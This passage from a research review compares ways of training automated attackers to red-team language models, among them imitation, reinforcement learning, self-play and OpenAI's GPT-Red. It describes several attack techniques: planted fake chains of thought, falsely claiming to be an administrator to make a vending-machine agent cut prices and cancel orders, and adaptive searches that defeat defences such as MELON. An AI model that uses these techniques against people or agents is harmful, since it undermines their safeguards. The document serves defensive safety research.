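Imitation had a higher success rate than plain reinforcement learning on 11 of the 16 targets, but its strategies were more alike on all 16. This seems to contradict the idea that examples preserve variety, though these examples may not have been varied to begin with, because they were successes from a search by the same kind of model as the attacker. The reinforcement-learning attackers also appear to have had a penalty for repetition, which the imitating attacker lacked.

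AutoDAN, a method that evolves handwritten jailbreaks, averaged 55.2% on the same targets, well above the 38.4% for AUTO-RT, which searches for strategies from scratch. Once the defences were in place and the defender knew what to expect, however, AutoDAN fell to 17.9% while AUTO-RT stayed at 38.2%.

### Targets that change

In Tava's experiments, a defender that kept learning delayed the narrowing of the attacker but didn't prevent it. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) also reset the attacker. They train a GFlowNet attacker for a while, then fine-tune the target to refuse the attacks found so far. They then return the attacker to its starting weights, empty its store of past attacks, and start the search again. The old attacks now receive little reward, and the reset attacker is no longer biased towards them. After five rounds, diversity stopped rising. They then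 train a final attacker to imitate the attacks from every round.

To compare what the two methods had found, the team hardened one copy of a target with attacks from an ordinary GFlowNet and another with attacks from Active Attacks. Prompts from Active Attacks still broke the first copy 31.28% of the time, while the GFlowNet's prompts broke the second only 0.07% of the time. These results suggest that Active Attacks had found almost everything the GFlowNet had, along with many other attacks. The extra fine-tuning took 78 minutes on top of 22.5 hours.

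The same project tested an attacker trained only to imitate harmful prompts from two public datasets. Targets hardened with its attacks resisted an average of 55.8% of attacks from all the methods tested. Hardening with attacks from a basic reinforcement learning method raised this to 81.5%, and hardening with Active Attacks raised it to 99.7%. But when the team used attacks found on one small model to harden nine others, average resistance was 75.6% with imitation, 72.7% with basic reinforcement learning and 98.6% with Active Attacks. Basic reinforcement learning had apparently found weaknesses specific to the model it trained against. The test somewhat favours Active Attacks, because its own attacks were among those the hardened models had to resist.

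In *self-play*, attacker and defender improve by playing against each other, and sometimes one model plays both. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary chat models. The model disguises a harmful request in the attacker role, then answers the disguised version in the defender role, and whatever one role gains the other loses. An attacker trained against a fixed defender settled into a few patterns, while self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse.

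The team also proves that self-play would make the defender safe if it reached a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero. If some attack could push its score below zero, the attacker would switch to that attack, and the defender would then do better by refusing, so no such attack exists at equilibrium. The proof covers only what the judge counts as unsafe, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

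### GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues combined self-play with many defenders and far more compute. They took tasks from OpenAI's ordinary model training, such as searching the web or editing code, and gave the attacker control of one small part of each, perhaps a search result or the body of an email. One round of training works like this:

1. The software picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a password.
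2. The attacker drafts attacks and tests them on the defender. It can see how the defender responds and sometimes the probabilities of its tokens.
3. The attacker submits one final attack. Programs and language models check that it stays within the rules, and an invalid attack earns 0.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.

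Without the validity checks, an attacker with this much freedom could easily cheat, for example by changing parts of the conversation that no outsider could reach. Running code also lets the attacker search efficiently. In one task it worked out a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities, and in another it wrote a script to test several versions of an attack in parallel.

#### Why many defenders help

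In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. When only the attacker was trained, it got better at breaking the defender it trained against but did worse against other defenders, and was more prone to mode collapse.

To see why more defenders help, suppose one trick works 60% of the time against one defender and 5% of the time against each of nine others. An attacker that trains only on the first defender can succeed 60% of the time with this trick alone. Against all ten, the trick averages 10.5%, so the attacker gains a lot by learning which attack suits which defender. Wallace's team saw signs of this when they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders. Attacks it found against one often failed against the others.

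#### What the training achieved

GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model, and the team calls it the largest documented safety training run. The team also mixed in ordinary tasks so that GPT-Red would keep its general abilities.

The team then reran scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition that GPT-Red had not trained on. Wallace and colleagues report in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

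Training doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did considerably better when it could test its attacks on the target first. Ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent give a fairer measure of the training, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red had the same tools. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

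GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The attack that worked used a known technique, falsely claiming to be an administrator.

The clearest sign that reward-only training can go beyond known attacks is the *fake chain of thought*. The attacker writes text that resembles the target's private reasoning, and the target treats the planted instructions as conclusions it has already reached. An early version of GPT-Red found this attack, which was new to the GPT-Red team. Its success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more. In the team's smaller self-play experiments, such complex attacks appeared only late in training, after simpler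 ones had stopped working.

People found the same idea independently. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, another team used a very similar attack in a winning entry to a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its version before that team published theirs. Either way, an attacker trained on the attacks known at the time could not have copied this one.

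GPT-Red may miss classes of attack that only people would think of. It is also known to be weaker on images and on attacks that take several turns, both of which it has trained on less.

#### A second large gain over prompting

*Slingshot*, the attacker in *David vs. Goliath* (2026), shows how much reinforcement learning can add to a prompted model. On very difficult tasks it had not seen, it succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for an untrained attacker whose prompt described attack strategies. Refusals fell from 66.8% to 10.0%, and the average number of attempts before the first success from 52.3 to 1.3.

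Within ten attempts, Slingshot succeeded on 80.4% of tasks and the untrained attacker on 15.0%. Slingshot failed every attempt on about a fifth of the tasks and succeeded roughly 83% of the time on the others, for an average of 67% per attempt. If it had a 67% chance on every task, ten attempts would be enough for practically all of them. Training therefore made it very reliable on most tasks but left it with little or no chance on the rest. More attempts would help less than the average suggests, and a different attacker might do better on the remaining fifth.

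### What does "without examples" mean?

The projects above all rely on rewards, but their attackers didn't start with the same knowledge of attacks.

| Attacker | Starting model | Attack knowledge besides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven attacker | GPT-2 | Whatever was in its pretraining data |
| Beutel's multi-step attacker | Instruction-following model without guardrails | One example in each prompt; jailbreak goals drawn from human red teaming |
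| AUTO-RT | Vicuna-7B | No predefined strategies |
| Active Attacks | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Its own earlier attacks, imitated at the end |
| Self-play by one model | Ordinary chat models | Harmful requests to disguise |
| GPT-Red | GPT-5.5 | Earlier training to resist automated attacks |

Active Attacks starts each round from a copy of the reference model. It is uncertain whether that model had any attack training, but if it did, the training would carry over into each round.

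*Pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, makes the question harder to answer because it uses the same objective as supervised fine-tuning. The web text used to pretrain recent models probably includes forum posts about jailbreaks and research papers on prompt injection, so these models have already learned to imitate some attacks, though the attacks were a tiny share of their data. GPT-2 is a cleaner case because its data predate chatbot jailbreaks, but it also produced the least convincing successes.

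GPT-Red had a further advantage because its starting model had already been trained to resist attacks, although MIT Technology Review reports that it had not been trained as a hacker. OpenAI had been using attacks from GPT-Red's precursors to train its production models since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its accounts differ). GPT-5.5's training therefore probably included many strong attacks, perhaps among them the fake chain of thought. Learning to recognize attacks may make it easier for a model to write them, although resisting an attack and writing one are different skills.

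GPT-Red shows that a strong model can become an excellent attacker without a separate imitation stage, but it leaves open whether a model with no knowledge of attacks could do the same.

### Why strong models and compute make examples less necessary

Reward-only training starts slowly when the attacker rarely succeeds. In the earlier example, with a 0.2% success rate, only 3% of groups of 16 attacks provide a learning signal. If the attacker starts at 13%, the rate of the human red-teamers above, 89% of groups provide one. A strong starting model can therefore skip the stage where attack examples help most.

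Testing drafts before submitting one has a similar effect. Suppose each draft has a 0.2% chance of working and the attacker can test 50 before it submits one. Even if it learns nothing from the failures, it has a 9.5% chance of finding a working attack, and the share of useful groups rises from 3% to about 80%. The developer gets this extra learning signal by using more compute, since the attacker makes 50 times as many queries.

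More compute also gives rare attack families a better chance of appearing. If one in a million of the attacker's attempts belongs to a certain family, a run of 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance of including it, and a run of ten million will almost certainly include it. But if the family appears only once in a billion attempts, the longer run has only a 1% chance. Even after a family appears, it may still disappear if another succeeds slightly more often, as Tava's results suggest.

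As targets get stronger, successful attacks again become too rare to provide much training signal. After training against GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of 16 single attacks would contain a success to learn from. The next attacker will need a stronger starting model, more attempts per round, easier defenders to train against, or examples of attacks that still work.

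### Would imitation have added anything?

Wallace's team did not train a second GPT-Red with an imitation stage, so we can't tell from GPT-Red's success what attack examples would have added. They might have made training cheaper, or helped GPT-Red find attacks in the 16% of scenarios where it failed. They might also have made no difference, or led it to favour old ideas.

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller project, gives some indication. It trains the attacker during the attack. For each harmful goal, the attacker writes 15 rounds of eight attacks, and after each round the software updates a small set of added weights, which are reset before the next goal. The reward gives partial credit for somewhat harmful replies, and the update concentrates on the highest-scoring attacks because one success is enough.

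Averaged over three attackers and four targets, this raised success within 120 attempts from 55.9% to 72.4%. The averages for each attacker are more informative:

| Attacker | 120 attempts, no updates | 120 attempts, with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| Published rewriting method | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 61.4% | 79.0% |

The plain model gained the most but finished below the point where the other two had started. Jailbreak-R1, which had trained on examples and then on rewards, began 23 points ahead of the plain model and finished 22 points ahead. Its earlier reinforcement learning may explain much of that lead. The rewriting method better shows the value of human knowledge, because it uses the plain model's weights and adds a known way of disguising requests. Its lead shrank from 30 points to 24. With only 120 attempts per goal, learning from the reward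 didn't replace what people already knew about attacking. GPT-Red had far more training and might have closed a gap like this.

Even this method relies on a kind of imitation, because it trains again on the best attacks from earlier rounds. When Hu and colleagues removed this feature, the plain attacker's success rate against Llama 3 fell from 66% to 46%, slightly below the 49% it achieved with no training. Replacing their update with GRPO's usual advantage reduced the success rate to 50%.

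It is also unclear which attack families GPT-Red never tries. Its attacks looked varied to its developers, even within a single scenario, but nobody has published a count of the families it covers. OpenAI still uses human red-teamers and sometimes gives GPT-Red a human-written attack and asks it to find variations.

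## When does an imitating attacker only repeat known attacks?

An attacker trained on examples can seem to search freely while only producing variations on known attacks, because it words every message differently. A tester may then misjudge what the results cover, which is less likely when they have asked for variations. This repetition can happen when the examples lack a family of attacks, are out of date, or show finished attacks without the search that led to them. It can also happen when the target was trained on the same examples. Few studies test imitating attackers for these problems, and most of the evidence comes from fixed sets of attacks, prompted attackers, or tasks unrelated to red teaming.

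### A family missing from the examples

An imitation stage can make the attacker less likely to use families of attacks that are missing from its examples. Suppose the original model uses an idea once in 1,000 attacks, and the imitation stage cuts this to once in 10,000. In a run of 1,000 attacks, the chance that the idea appears at all, and so can earn a reward, falls from 63% to about 10%. Even if the idea does appear and earn a reward, it can stay rare, as the earlier example of two equally good families showed.

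An imitating attacker can recombine the techniques it has learned, but recombination cannot supply a missing technique. With 34 techniques there are 561 possible pairs, and removing one technique rules out 33 of them. Recombination is still a common and fair defence against the charge of copying. *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (2025), which trains a small model to imitate attacks from a larger one, argues that the small model selects, combines and rewrites templates to suit each request, and that all language generation relies on earlier patterns anyway.

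Some systems that start from known tactics also add others. *ATTCK-R* gives its attackers an initial set of tactics and lets them revise it. Of the eight tactics that appeared most often in the final sets, two were not in the initial set. These two appeared in 67% and 50% of the 24 pairings of attacker and target. Judging by their names, though, both build up context gradually, much like the escalation people already used in multi-turn attacks, so they may not be new to the field.

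Much of the success of such systems also seems to come from known attacks. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes MemoAttack, which keeps a memory of attacks and can also mutate them or invent others. In one set of tests, it succeeded on 93% of goals within 80 attempts. The success rate fell by 21 percentage points without the memory and by 7 without mutation and invention. The results for AutoRedTeamer are more favourable to new attacks. Zhou and colleagues found that it achieved 75% of goals with only human-developed attacks in its library, 78% with only attacks its own agent had proposed, and 82% with both.

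These three systems keep their attacks in a list or memory that they can extend during a run. An attacker that stores what it learned from examples only in its weights has no such list, so these results may overstate what it can do.

Reinforcement learning after imitation can also take an attacker beyond its examples. DialTree began switching between languages, which its 397 example conversations didn't teach. But a long imitation stage may make this harder. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which studies other tasks, warns that too much supervised training makes a model's outputs more uniform, which limits exploration during reinforcement learning. DialTree may therefore have benefited from its small set of examples.

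### Examples that have aged

Developers collect public jailbreaks and train their models to resist them, so a jailbreak can stop working soon after it is published. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three recent Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply as harmful.

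| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates included ciphers, encodings and stock role-play. Franco tried six templates on each request and counted each as a separate attempt. Even if every success had been on a different request, the templates would have worked on only 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5.

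The tree search could refine its prompts after each refusal, so it had far more chances per request. In the persuasion attack, an attacker model wrote one message using a known persuasion strategy and saw no feedback. Persuasion still did better than the templates against both models tested with them, which suggests that fixed wording stops working sooner than the idea behind it.

An old family of attacks can also start working again. Persuasion was almost useless against Fable 5 but succeeded 18 times as often against its successor, Fable 5.1. Part of the increase may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer one against Fable 5.1. Tree search gained much less, but it can make up for a weak attacker by trying many messages, while persuasion relies on a single message, so a better attacker might help persuasion most. If the weakness did return, a tester who had deleted the old persuasion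 examples would have been less likely to notice.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, also ran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell with each release. But ageing explains only part of the older methods' weakness. Some scored well below their originally reported results because they had rewritten the harmful request so heavily that the target answered a different question, which looser judges had counted as success. Small models also sometimes resisted complicated attacks because they couldn't follow the instructions, so a more capable model can be easier to break with the same attack.

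For prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition. None worked on GPT-5.6, and the one apparent success was a grading error. They also took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on models that GPT-Red had not trained against. These attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

These results all concern replayed attacks or published methods, not an attacker trained on old examples. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) did fine-tune an attacker, on jailbreaks that use a story to disguise a harmful request. It warns that updates to target models may make its attack patterns less effective, but it didn't measure any decline.

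#### How fast do jailbreaks change?

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested how well a detector trained on early jailbreaks recognises later ones. They collected 3,900 dated jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained the detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, but it still recognised more than nine in ten.

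Most of the later jailbreaks therefore resembled the early ones closely enough for a classifier to spot them. The real drift may be faster, because the team left out automated attacks and sampled many of the jailbreaks by popularity on a sharing site, where old jailbreaks could keep appearing. Recognising a new jailbreak is also easier than inventing it, so an attacker trained on the same month of data might fail to produce far more than 5.5% of what came later.

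Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, dispute the idea of an escalating arms race. They analysed samples from over two million conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats. In the conversations that had dates, users' messages did not become more complex or more toxic over time. The chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which they attribute to model updates.

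The ideas behind jailbreaks could have changed even though their complexity stayed stable. The team measured features such as length, vocabulary and how predictable the text was, and a new trick can be as short and plain as an old one. They also counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt only if a classifier rated the user's message as toxic, which would exclude well-disguised requests. The study still suggests that old examples are a reasonable guide to how ordinary users write, even if they don't predict well what a determined attacker will try.

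### Copying the words without the search

A collection of successful attacks usually contains only the finished messages. The person who wrote one may have tried thirty others first, read the refusals and worked out what was causing them. An attacker trained without a record of this process learns to imitate the finished messages, but not how to develop one that works against a different target.

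The search matters most when a defence has an unusual weakness. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an AI agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the action as the result of text planted in the data. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke MELON 76% of the time with a search that had no information about this mechanism. When they gave the search a description of MELON, it soon found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%. Before MELON existed, attackers would have had no reason to write injections that did this.

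#### Does supervised training only memorise?

A wider dispute about fine-tuning bears on whether examples can teach a method as well as a style. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the test replaced compass directions with instructions such as "left" and "right". The table gives results under the changed rules for the text-only versions of the tasks.

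| Task | Starting model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, per step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Supervised training made the model perform worse under the new rules, while reinforcement learning made it perform better. But the team started reinforcement learning from a model that had already had some supervised training, which they found necessary to stabilise its output format. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on imitation alone, but not against a short imitation stage before reinforcement learning.

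In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure in the card game and a box-pushing puzzle. To find the cause, they tested the fine-tuned models on a version of each task that displayed the new rules but scored answers by the old ones. The models mostly did about as well as in training, so they could still solve the problems but were ignoring the new instructions. Because the instructions had been identical in every training example, the models had learned to treat them as irrelevant. Varying the instructions during training removed most of the problem.

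For harder puzzles, the examples also had to include written reasoning. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the team took that reasoning from the correct answers of a model it had already trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that imitation could pass on what reinforcement learning had found, but not that imitation could have found it on its own.

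Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, give the best evidence that a model can learn a method from examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game that included wrong turns and corrections. The model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. It rose only to 17.0% when they instead trained the model on about 20,000 varied mathematics problems with the exploratory reasoning removed. Weaker models trained on similar long solutions gained little and mainly copied the solutions' length.

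Ren's team also found that performance on unfamiliar tasks often fell early in training and recovered only after several passes through the data. An attacker trained for only one or two passes, like several in the earlier sections, might therefore seem more prone to copying than it would after more training. But more passes may also reduce the variety of its attacks, which is why Perez's team stopped after one.

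Other researchers accept that supervised training generalises less well and try to fix it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the training data for models that handle images and text. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.01 then gets a fiftieth of the weight of one at 0.5. This improved results in mathematics and programming, but it could be a poor choice for an attacker, because learning a family of attacks that the model rarely writes depends on those unlikely tokens.

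None of these papers trained an attacker. The closest result in red teaming is a side experiment in *Jailbreak-R1*, where thinking before an attack helped only after the attacker had trained on examples with reasoning. If the other findings carry over, training examples should come from many targets and include failed attempts and the reasons for each change. An attacker whose examples all involve one chatbot may learn to ignore the target's replies, as Lin's models ignored their instructions. Many of the attackers described so far are small models, which may copy the look of a careful search without learning to search.

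### When attacker and target learn from the same examples

The problems above make an attacker weaker, which a tester may notice. But if the target was trained on the same public examples that the attacker imitates, the attacker's low success rate looks like evidence that the target is safe.

Suppose a target is vulnerable to ten families of attack, each of which works half the time, and public collections contain six of them. Training the target on these collections cuts the success rate of those six to 1% but leaves the other four at 50%. An attacker that has learned from the same collections writes attacks from those six families in 98% of its attempts. It succeeds about 2% of the time, while an attacker that used all ten families equally would succeed about 21% of the time.

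Nasr's team, with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found even larger gaps in real defences. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Many of the original evaluations used fixed collections of attacks or general-purpose search methods with small budgets. The team instead adapted their attacks to each defence and used much more compute. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

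The study tested Meta-SecAlign, the injection-resistant model that Yin's team later attacked. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time, and an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. In the same study, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, on every HarmBench goal tested. An imitating attacker would probably score between the fixed and adaptive attacks, because it writes new text but tends to reuse old ideas. The study didn't include one, so we don't know how close its score would be to that of the fixed attacks.

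The successful attacks often used familiar ideas. One used the common technique of presenting a harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Nasr's team proposed no fundamentally new kind of attack, and they argue that existing ideas are enough when someone adapts them carefully. This is encouraging for imitation, provided that the attacker then learns from its current target.

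Testers also have good reason to keep using known attacks, because real attackers use them. A model that fails against last year's jailbreaks is unsafe even if it resists other attacks. But resisting known attacks is not evidence that a model will resist unpublished ones.

The same mistake is possible without public data. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded against it in less than 4% of attempts in the competition scenarios, but this tested the model against the same attacker it had trained on. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on attacks, datasets and kinds of task that they had kept out of its training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test, which is worse than the 4% figure suggests. These tests included some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain all the failures.

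### Two tests for repetition

The withheld-family test sketched earlier needs three attackers: one trained on the full set of examples, one on a set that leaves out one family of attacks, and one on the reward alone. For the second set, researchers would also have to remove examples that combine the withheld family with others, and replace all the removed examples with the same number from the remaining families.

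The target must be vulnerable to the missing family, or an attacker's failure to find it tells researchers little. Ideally, the target would also be well defended against the other families, so that repeating them earns little reward. If the reward-only attacker finds the missing family and the one trained on examples without it doesn't, the examples have probably narrowed the search. If neither finds it, the base model may be unlikely to produce it. To be 95% confident that an attacker uses a family less than once in 10,000 attacks, researchers would have to see about 30,000 attacks without it. They should also repeat the test with several families, since some are easier than others to find by starting from similar attacks.

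A date-split test would train the attacker only on examples from before a certain date, then check whether it finds attacks that people discovered later. This is closer to what testers need, because they can't choose which families of attack will appear in the future. The base model's training data must also end before that date, or it may include descriptions of the later attacks. Publication dates are an imperfect guide, because someone may have used an attack privately for months before it was published. Researchers should also count the attacker's successes that belong to no family known at the cut-off date, whether or not anyone else discovered them later.

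Nobody appears to have published either test for an imitating attacker. Piet's team ran a date-split test on detectors, and Wallace's team withheld classes of attack from a defender. In the AUTO-RT test by Liu and colleagues, the imitating attacker fell to 6.2% after defences against its first strategies. This comes close to withholding a family, but the team blocked strategies that the attacker had already found and did not remove any from its examples. Li compared investigators trained on WildChat and UltraChat, but this changed the whole collection, so the comparison can't show the effect of a missing family.

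### Keeping the attacker from repeating itself

The simplest way to keep examples from going out of date is to refresh them. Piet's team retrained their detector every week on its own labels instead of new human ones, and cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, and it failed on completely new kinds of attack. An attacker could also retrain on its recent successes, but MART's attacker did this and ran out of successes as its target improved. New public examples help only until developers train on them too, so private findings from human testers are likely to stay useful for longer.

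Rewarding the attacker for distance from the examples it imitated addresses repetition more directly. The novelty rewards described earlier mostly compare an attack with the attacker's own previous ones, as do the Frank-Wolfe penalties, so they don't necessarily push the attacker away from those examples. A version of Beutel's reward that compared each attack with the examples would push the attacker away from them.

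The attacker can earn this reward by paraphrasing if the similarity score reflects wording, so the score should compare strategies. The reward also penalises the attacks that are supposed to provide the first successes. It would make sense to start with an ordinary reward and add the distance term once the attacker succeeds regularly, but this schedule is untested.

The third remedy is to keep some attackers that have never trained on the examples and pool their findings with those of the imitators. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) suits this role because it is designed to rely as little as possible on human jailbreak strategies, though its base model has probably read about some of them. Human testers provide a further check. On a subset of Nasr's scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every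 time. The comparison is uneven because it sets one search against hundreds of people, but testers can still use it to find what the automated attacker missed.
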